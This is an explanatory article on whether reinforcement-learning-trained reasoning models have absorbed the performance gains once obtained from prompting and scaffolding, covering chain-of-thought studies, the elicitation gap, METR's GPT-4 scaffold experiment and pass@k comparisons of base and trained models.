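# Did training reasoning models absorb the gains once won by prompting?

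## From "think step by step" to models trained to reason

A large language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and prompting means changing that text, without changing the model, to get better answers. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers got much higher scores from existing models by prompting them differently and building software around them. From September 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to produce a long chain of reasoning before each answer without being asked. By the end of 2025, most new large language models did this by default, according to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a review of the year from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

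Some of the old prompting work thus became unnecessary, though it is harder to say how much. This matters because a finished model that can do far more than its ordinary score suggests may jump in measured ability, perhaps past a human level, as soon as somebody finds a better way of using it. If training has already absorbed those gains, such jumps should come mainly with new models.

### Worked examples, and one sentence

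A user can give a model a task alone (zero-shot prompting) or with a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). In the early 2020s, each example in a few-shot prompt was usually a question and a bare answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary prompt gave only the answer, 11, while their version put the working first: two cans of three make six balls, and five plus six is eleven. The next question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. In their illustration, the model answered 27 after the bare example and 9, the correct answer, after the example with working. The intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought.

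Eight such examples raised the score of Google's PaLM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. This version of PaLM had 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-3 went from 15.6% to 46.9%. For the previous best score, 55%, developers had retrained GPT-3 on the task and trained a second model to check its answers. PaLM exceeded that score without being retrained on the task. The gains depended on both the problem and the model. On word problems that need a single step, PaLM scored 94.1% whether or not the examples included chains of thought. The smallest PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, did slightly worse on GSM8K with chains of thought (4.1% against 4.9%), because small models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense.

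Writing out the steps should help because a model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, which leaves little room for a problem with several stages if it answers immediately. When it writes the stages out, each result becomes part of the text it continues from. Wei and colleagues tested other explanations on LaMDA, another Google model, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 14.3% with chains of thought. To test whether the extra tokens alone explained the gain, they had the model print a row of dots before answering, and it scored 6.4%. To test whether the reasoning merely called up relevant knowledge, they moved it after the answer, and the model scored 6.1%. With only an equation before the answer, it scored 5.4%. These results suggest that the gain came from sensible steps written in words before the answer. Wei and colleagues concluded that ordinary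 prompting gives only "a lower bound" on what a model can do.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples. They put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer and let the model continue. Then they gave it the question and its reasoning, with a second prompt asking for the final answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples written for the task did better, reaching 93.0% and 48.7%, but the one general sentence achieved about four fifths of their gain on each test.

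Only part of the increase came from reasoning. One task asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or have not flipped it, a yes-or-no question that guessing gets right about half the time. The model scored 12.8% without the phrase and 91.4% with it. But when Kojima and colleagues changed only the wording that asked for the final answer, the model scored 53.8% without any reasoning, so roughly half of the gain on this task came from getting an answer in a usable form. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the phrase lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

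These results are for models from 2022. By September 2024, OpenAI had said that leading models scored too high on GSM8K for the test to distinguish between them.

### Voting over several answers

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same question can yield different chains of thought. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 responses to each question and took the most common final answer. This raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

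The method works when correct attempts agree more often than wrong ones do. Suppose a model gets a problem right on 40% of attempts, and its errors are scattered over a dozen different numbers, none of which appears more than 10% of the time. A single attempt will probably fail, but in 40 attempts the right answer gets about 16 votes and no wrong answer gets more than about four. Wei and colleagues had found that in 46% of the wrong answers they examined, the chain of thought was almost correct apart from a slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and such slips can lead to different wrong numbers. If a model makes the same mistake most of the time, voting selects that mistake. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, and making 40 attempts takes 40 times as much computation as making one. It is an early case of run-time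 computation, which is computation used while answering, through longer reasoning, more attempts or more checking.

### Training on checked answers

All these methods leave the model unchanged, but developers also train models in stages. The first stage, on large amounts of text, produces the base model, and everything after it is post-training. Before reasoning models, reinforcement learning in post-training usually relied on human feedback. People compared answers, developers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences, and the reward model scored the first model's output. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a program that checks the answer, and gave the method its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model receives a fixed reward if its answer passes the check and none otherwise.

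DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published the procedure in detail. The Chinese company began with a base model and a stock of problems with known answers. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts, each with its own reasoning. A program compared the final answer with the known one or, for code, ran a set of tests; a smaller check covered the format. The algorithm then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

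$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which determines how far training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. If 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of correct attempts more likely and those of wrong attempts less likely, within limits on how far the model may move at once. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the problem provides no training signal. This kind of training therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

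The reward applies to the whole attempt, not to individual steps. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that every token in a response receives the same reward, for instance +1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it is not. Flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer is therefore rewarded as much as a sound proof, and the habits that tend to produce right answers prevail only over a great many problems.

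DeepSeek's set-up also shows how a prompt can be built directly into training. DeepSeek put each training question in a template that instructed the model to think first and answer afterwards, and used a format check to reward it for doing so. The instruction is another form of Kojima's sentence, but here the developer supplies it and the model learns which kinds of thinking earn rewards. Researchers disagree over whether such training adds ability. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that it amplifies behaviour already latent in the base model.

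### o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1

The first widely known reasoning model was o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which described the training only in outline, the model learned through large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought to correct its mistakes, break down hard steps and try another approach when one failed. On the 2024 papers of the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 9.3% of problems with one attempt each, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1, then unreleased, solved 74.4%. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published on o1-preview's release, the software developer Simon Willison suggested that one could see the model as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick.

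DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 for anyone to download. Its forerunner, R1-Zero, is more instructive because DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it reasoning written by people. Over 10,400 training steps, its single-attempt score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it checked earlier steps and changed approach more often. Late in the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and length and accuracy both jumped. The company then built R1 with further rounds of training, some on human-style examples, to make the reasoning easier to read and the model more useful outside mathematics and code. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME.

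Part of the improvement in these figures comes from extra computation that models now do by default at run time, and somebody still pays for it. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 on a broad index of tests with reasoning switched on and 55 with it off, but used 160 million tokens instead of 7.4 million. The improvement was also uneven, because training took up the gains first where a program could check an answer quickly. DeepSeek-AI noted that R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and that it was not hugely better than the company's ordinary model at software engineering, where slow tests had kept reinforcement learning to a small scale.

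### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is any effort to get a finished model to show the best performance it can reach. For the UK's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, it runs from carefully written prompts to access to outside tools, and its purpose in safety work is to avoid underestimating what a model can do. Many of the stronger methods use a scaffold, or harness: software around the model that gives it tools, loops, memory or several roles. The elicitation gap puts a number on what such effort adds:

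*elicitation gap = best score known without retraining the model − score in default use*

The term was in use by March 2024, when METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, used it in a report on how far extra work could improve AI agents. METR's guidelines from the same month used a broader definition that also included what an outsider might achieve by further training. The definition above excludes retraining, and so distinguishes what a user can get out of a model from what a developer can build into the next one.

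Because the gap is defined by the best known method, it can widen when someone finds a better one, even if the model hasn't changed. An elicitation overhang is ability that a released model has but that nobody has yet drawn out, so no one can measure it directly.

A rise in default scores does not prove that the gap between default and best-prompted performance has shrunk. Suppose an older model scores 40% by default and 55% with the best prompt anyone has found, a gap of 15 points. Its successor scores 70% by default. Training has then completely absorbed the older model's gain, meaning that an improvement that once needed a prompt or scaffold is now default behaviour. But if the best scaffold takes the successor to 90%, its gap is 20 points, larger than before.

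OpenAI's figures for o1 include cases of both outcomes. The table compares a single attempt per problem with a majority vote over 64 attempts on the AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME, one attempt | AIME, vote of 64 | Difference | GPQA, one attempt | GPQA, vote of 64 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 | 50.6% | 56.1% | 5.5 |
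| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 | 73.3% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 | 77.3% | 78.0% | 0.7 |

Voting added almost nothing to o1's score on the science questions. On the AIME mathematics problems, it added twice as much to o1's score as to GPT-4o's, and o1 reached 93% when OpenAI used a trained scoring function to pick among 1,000 attempts. GPT-4o probably gained so little on the AIME because it almost never found the right answer, which left few correct attempts to vote for. The comparison is only a rough guide to the full gap, since it covers one or two techniques and OpenAI ran o1 at its highest reasoning setting, not at an ordinary user's.

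### Three possible answers

Reasoning models may now do unprompted what careful users once had to ask for, in which case neither clever wording nor extra software would move their scores much. There is some evidence for this in the case of wording. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* reports that the company's elaborate Medprompt recipe took GPT-4 to 90.2% on a medical exam benchmark, and that o1-preview reached 96% without it. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared three successive models, the last of them GPT-5, on 100 problems. Their zero-shot scores were 86%, 88% and 97%, and a simple chain-of-thought prompt added 5, 5 and 2 points. The smaller gain for GPT-5 is consistent with a closing gap, but it is weak evidence because a model at 97% can gain at most 3 points.

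The gap may instead have moved from the wording of prompts to scaffolds and run-time computation. A scaffold can let a model look up facts it never learned and test whether code runs, which a chain of thought alone cannot do. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that, just before reasoning models took over, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. If the gap moved, differences of that size between scaffolds should persist in reasoning models while differences between prompts fade.

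The remaining possibility is that every new model brings a new gap. A stronger model can carry out longer plans and use tools better, so each release would open up methods that were useless on the one before, and developers would then train some of those methods into its successor. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on a test of web research and file handling. On the harder of two levels, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by as much as 28 percentage points, after excluding runs spoiled by a software fault, and changed the smaller Claude models' scores by less. This contradicted Starace's preregistered prediction that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to their scaffolds. But Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the study doesn't show how much of that difference the models' own reasoning would have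 removed.

Each of the three answers could be right about a different kind of task. For example, better wording might no longer help in arithmetic, while scaffolds still matter in software. The hardest part is telling whether a gap has moved or keeps returning, because that requires running the same tests on several generations of models and spending about the same effort to get the best out of each.

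## How large the gap was before reasoning models

The best estimates of the elicitation gap before September 2024 come from a December 2023 survey of published techniques and a March 2024 experiment on GPT-4. Both concern models that developers have since replaced, so their figures are only a baseline for judging whether the gap has shrunk.

### Gains measured in training computation

Researchers often test a new technique on the benchmarks that suit it, which makes gains hard to compare. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a multiple-choice knowledge test may be improvements of quite different sizes. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted each gain into the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. They called this the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose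 that developers train a model with computation $C$, that it reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and that a model without the technique would need computation $C'$ to reach the same score. Then:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means the technique improves performance on that test as much as training with five times the computation would. A gain of 1 means it adds nothing.

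Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and worked from other researchers' results. Chain-of-thought prompting is a simple case. Google trained the versions of PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same 780 billion tokens, and training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

- PaLM 62B: 6 × 62 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ operations
- PaLM 540B: 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

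On GSM8K, the smaller model with chains of thought did better than the larger model with ordinary examples. To get the same improvement from training alone, Google would have needed about 9 times the computation, and possibly more, since the smaller model beat the larger one rather than matching it.

The survey covered ways developers or users might improve a model after its first training run. It sorted them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better data for further training. The table gives one example of each.

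| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of original training) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; no significant gain on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times |
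| Scaffolding | LATS, which searches through possible actions and learns from failed ones | Over 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choice of solution | A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on GSM8K | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data | InstructGPT, trained on human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions; over 130 on some other tests; none on many | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

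Most of the survey's estimates were above 5 and many were above 20. The one-time cost was typically below 1% of the original training cost, so people who couldn't afford to train a leading model could still improve one.

These figures cover more than the elicitation gap, which excludes retraining. InstructGPT, Toolformer and the verifier all required further training. Among the examples in the table, only chain of thought and LATS leave every model unchanged. The largest gain by far came from InstructGPT's post-training, but Davidson and colleagues warned that it was inflated because the test measured how well people liked the model's responses, which OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to improve.

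### Why the estimates vary so much

The same technique can have very different compute-equivalent gains on different tests. Google trained PaLM further on scientific papers to make Minerva, then used majority voting to choose Minerva's answers. Davidson and colleagues fitted a line relating PaLM's scores to its training compute and used it to convert Minerva's improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. The gain was about 6 on GSM8K and 1.2 million on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They considered some of these results implausibly high.

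The measure depends on how much a model benefits from extra training. If a much larger model does only slightly better on a test, even a modest improvement from prompting is equivalent to a huge amount of training. And if a task requires browsing the web or running code, no amount of training lets a model without those tools do it. The gain from adding the tools can't be meaningfully converted into training, so the survey gives no figure for several of the scaffolds it describes.

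The estimated gain also depends on which models are compared. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so it was weaker than it should have been for what it cost to train, which made chain of thought look more valuable by comparison. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models of 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, on eight tests that were mostly less mathematical. On seven of them the gain was between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems called Aqua, chain of thought raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score by more than 10 points, but the formula gave 0.05, which would mean that chain of thought did harm. The formula failed because, without chain of thought, the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

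Published techniques are also a selected sample, because methods that don't work often go unpublished. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their method does well, and they are more likely to compare it with a larger model when the comparison is flattering. Davidson and colleagues selected further by taking each technique's results from a single paper and usually keeping the highest gain when they could calculate it for several pairs of models on the same test. The survey is therefore better evidence of what enhancements could do in favourable conditions than of what a typical user was missing.

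The gains from different techniques also can't be multiplied together. A user who already picks the most common of 40 answers may get less from a verifier, because both methods correct some of the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish in this way, but found few studies that measured techniques both separately and together.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR's March 2024 experiment avoided some of these difficulties by running different versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. It was meant to give a rough idea of how much to adjust a model's measured score to allow for what several more months of elicitation might add. METR (2024) proposed, in an example protocol for testing dangerous abilities, that evaluators make this adjustment before comparing the score with a danger threshold.

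METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. Some required the model to write short programs, repair a faulty server, build a small web server or copy a simple online game. Others involved difficult science questions, web research or rough numerical estimates. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the total weight. METR had not used any of these tasks while developing its scaffolds.

In the first of the experiment's two stages, METR put three versions of GPT-4 into the same basic scaffold, which let them run commands and Python code. These were the base model, OpenAI's March 2023 release and its June 2023 update. Because all three shared a base model, differences between them reflected OpenAI's post-training. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model.

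METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three steps. The second scaffold used OpenAI's chat format and built-in tool calling. The third added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning, along with better prompts. The fourth had the model propose eight actions at every step and took the one rated highest by a reward model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions. Every agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had stopped rising.

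With the basic scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of tasks and the June version on 30%. The most elaborate scaffold raised the June version's success rate to 38%. METR, working from unrounded figures, put the two gains at 26 and 8 percentage points. The 26-point gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold.

The second gain, from 30% to 38%, was not statistically significant. Each figure had a margin of error of 6 points either way. If the two results were independent, the true gain could be anything from nothing to about 16 points, so the experiment doesn't show that better scaffolding was useless. METR also tried two well-known open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than its own basic scaffold with the same model.

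Post-training thus supplied roughly three quarters of the rise from 5% to 38% fifteen months before o1-preview, so absorption began before reasoning models. By June 2023, OpenAI had made GPT-4 far better at following instructions and acting on them, and a scaffold could add little without those abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI later built GPT-5 by doing more post-training on a smaller model. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) proposes that post-training now substitutes for much of the scaffolding around coding agents.

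The split between 26 and 8 points is uncertain, partly because the two efforts were so unequal. METR spent only a day or two writing prompts for the base model and thought that more work would probably have raised its score, so prompting alone might have achieved some of the 26 points. METR also tested its better scaffolds only on a model that OpenAI had already improved, when the easiest gains may have been gone.

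The choice of tasks may have inflated both numbers. METR looked for tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for these agents, and it included some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one of the tasks it tried. A wider range of difficulty would have included more tasks that every agent solved or every agent failed, which would have reduced the differences.

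The estimates may also be too low. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, and OpenAI may have done less to optimise GPT-4 for those, leaving more room for easy improvements. METR could train models only through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and it did not try some obvious methods, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. In its guide to these resources, METR judged that others could probably do significantly better, especially with access to the model's weights.

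The best public scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified added about 29 points, more than three times the 8 points METR gained. But that was the best result on a single well-known benchmark, whereas METR was one team working across a mixture of tasks. The size of the gap before reasoning models therefore depended on the tasks and on how much work went into the scaffold. A competent team might add several points to a well-trained model on a varied set of moderately easy tasks, while the best scaffold could nearly double the model's score on a benchmark that attracted sustained work.

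### SaferAI's forecast

Neither study measured how quickly the gap grows as people keep working on the same model. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation. They had in mind published or stolen models, which other people can keep improving for years.

The analysis lists techniques published between May 2020 and October 2023, with guesses at how much each would help on an average task, and then discounts for overlap. For example, it gives few-shot prompting a compute-equivalent gain of 26 and chain of thought a gain of 3. Because their benefits partly overlap, it takes the square root of 3 before multiplying, which gives 26 × 1.7 ≈ 45 for prompting as a whole. It combines the five types of enhancement in a similar way and fits a line to the totals over time.

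The line rose about tenfold a year, meaning that each year of new techniques would improve an existing model as much as training it with ten times the computation. Other discounts they considered defensible gave annual increases of about 4 to 40 times. With their figures for October 2023, the formula implies a total gain of roughly 45,000 times, although hardly anyone had measured how several techniques worked together.

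Lifland and colleagues admitted that much of this was guesswork and asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. The later techniques often used far more run-time computation per answer, which accounts for part of the trend. The researchers also expected returns to diminish for any fixed model. They suggested that no scaffold would make GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

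They recommended that future work look mainly at raw scores, and their data show why. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% by default and 86.9% with LATS, which used about 168 times the run-time computation. GPT-4 rose from an average of 79% to 94.4%. The stronger model gained less, but it also had less room to improve. Its starting point was also uncertain, since four papers had reported default scores from 67% to 87%.

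Nobody appears to have checked whether the forecast was right. A fair test would take a model from 2023, apply the best techniques from each later year and see how fast its scores rose. Aaron Scher explains in a forum post that people rarely do this because developers replace a flagship model within months, which leaves little reason to keep working on an old one, and because the tasks people care about change every couple of years. A later SaferAI paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), grades the written safety policies of 12 companies rather than measuring gains. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives Lifland's later best guess that all software progress amounted to about 6.3-fold a year. That is lower than the tenfold forecast for enhancements alone, but it is also an estimate, and of a different quantity,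 so it can't settle whether the forecast was right.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), the nearest thing to a follow-up, applies the same unit to reasoning models. It fitted a curve relating training computation to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models, and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training computation to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Estimates across several tests and models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. It also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results with and without extended reasoning, and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to thinking for longer. This split assumes that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

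A gain of 10 is close to what Davidson and colleagues calculated for chain of thought on PaLM's mathematics problems, and well above the 1.2 to 2 they found with the newer models. It was also broader than the gains from many earlier enhancements. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, although most of those benchmarks consist of closed questions with easily checked answers.

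## Training experiments: does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

When reinforcement learning doubles a model's score, the model may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. In that case, the developer would have used RLVR once to draw out ability that users might have drawn out themselves with better prompts or more attempts. But the model may also have learned to solve problems that no prompt and no realistic number of attempts would have got it to solve before.

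If RLVR only draws out ability, it can at most close the elicitation gap, by raising the default score to the best that anyone could get from the base model. If it also adds ability, the trained model can do things that nobody could have got the base model to do. Most experiments on this question give a base model and its trained version many attempts at the same problems.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so:

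$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts will fail 64 times in a row about 4% of the time, so its pass@64 is about 96%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. To estimate it, researchers usually make a larger number of attempts, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ attempts would include at least one of them:

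$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k at large *k* measures how many problems it can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

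A high pass@k helps a user only if something, such as a set of software tests, can pick out the correct attempt. Researchers use pass@k to see whether the base model ever finds a solution, so it doesn't need to be practical for them.

### What ideal training could do

In theory, a common form of reinforcement learning can only draw ability out. Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to question $x$, let $r(x,y)$ be the reward, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty, which uses a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions (the KL divergence). The model that gets the best balance of reward and penalty is:

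$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the weight of every correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the wrong ones alone. If $p$ is the starting model's total chance of being right and $p^*$ is the ideal trained model's, then:

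$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds of a correct answer rise by the same factor on every question. If the factor is 50, a 5% chance becomes about 72% and a 0.01% chance becomes about 0.5%. A chance of zero stays at zero, but every chance between zero and one rises, so pass@k should rise at every *k*.

Real training departs from this ideal in several ways. A language model gives almost every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the chance of a correct answer is rarely exactly zero. But a correct attempt must turn up during training to matter, and with 16 attempts at each problem, a one-in-a-million chance is effectively zero.

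The formula also treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one problem can help or harm performance on another. Training also proceeds in rounds, so a model that has improved on easier problems may start to solve harder ones it previously failed, and then receive rewards for those too.

The penalty is often very weak or absent. Several published experiments use $\beta = 0.001$. Taken literally, the formula implies that this setting would multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$, making one practically certain wherever the model had any realistic chance of producing it. Real runs fall far short of that because they are limited mainly by which correct attempts the model happens to find and how well it generalises from them, which the formula doesn't describe.

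### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics they used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. They gave both versions the same prompt, with no worked examples. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up over tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them.

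The table shows results for one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, over the course of training. Omni-MATH consists of olympiad-level problems, 821 of which Yue and colleagues kept out of training. MATH500 has 500 easier competition problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
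| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On Omni-MATH, the single-attempt score almost tripled, while the score over 256 attempts fell by about five points. Most of the single-attempt improvement came in the first 150 training steps, when the score over many attempts fell little or not at all. The clear losses came later, as the single-attempt score levelled off. The base model's lead over many attempts was larger in some other comparisons, such as about 9 points over 128 attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model on a set of science and mathematics questions.

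The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as the models they started from. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had never solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach and does not give them new ones.

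They found a different pattern with distillation, in which a smaller model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one. A distilled model did better than its base model at every *k*, so pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

Under the ideal formula, no problem should become less solvable, so the formula can't account for the losses. Yue and colleagues tested two possible causes. Raising the randomness of the trained model's output to match the base model's recovered only part of the loss. Adding a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model made pass@128 much worse and hardly changed pass@1. Their results show that these runs found few new solutions and made some problems less solvable. Those losses could hide a modest number of new solutions in the totals.

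Newer models show much the same convergence. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on 120 AIME problems. For the smaller model, training raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8% but left pass@256 almost unchanged, at 61.6% before and 61.4% after. For the larger one, pass@1 rose from 19.8% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 66.8%.

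### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, however, a model may reach the right answer by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23% chance of hitting the right one in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024. If the base model guesses more widely than the trained model, it might catch up without solving the problems.

Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model sometimes answered correctly without writing any reasoning, which left 18. The base model still caught up with the trained model on these. Of the six hard problems they could judge for each model, the base model had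 valid reasoning for five and the trained model for four.

These checks cover few problems, but programming provides separate evidence. A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by a lucky guess, and the curves for programming looked like those for mathematics. Lucky guesses probably inflate every model's pass@256 on the AIME somewhat, but they don't explain the overall pattern.

### Training on one problem

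If training mostly draws out existing ability, it shouldn't need much new information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as after training on about 1,200 problems that included this one. Before step 100, the model was already solving the training problem almost every time, but its average score on six mathematics tests still rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

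Many other problems worked nearly as well. One of the best involves finding the wind's speed from its pressure on a sail, and the last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048. The untrained model usually managed everything before that step. Training rewarded the answer 12.8, although the cube root is closer to 12.7, the answer the untrained model gave in 58% of its attempts. Training on this problem still improved the model's performance in unrelated areas of mathematics. It is hard to see how a slightly wrong answer to one question about wind could teach a model number theory, so most of the ability behind the improvement must already have been in the model.

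But some of the improvement came from learning to format answers, not from better mathematics. A grading program marks an answer wrong if it can't find it in the expected place, and the untrained model often failed to put it there. Wang and colleagues found that learning the right format accounted for much of the gain from training on some single problems, and for a similar share of the gain from training on the full set. They also raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points with no reward for correct answers, using only a training term that encourages varied output. A base model's low starting score can therefore make RLVR look more powerful than it is.

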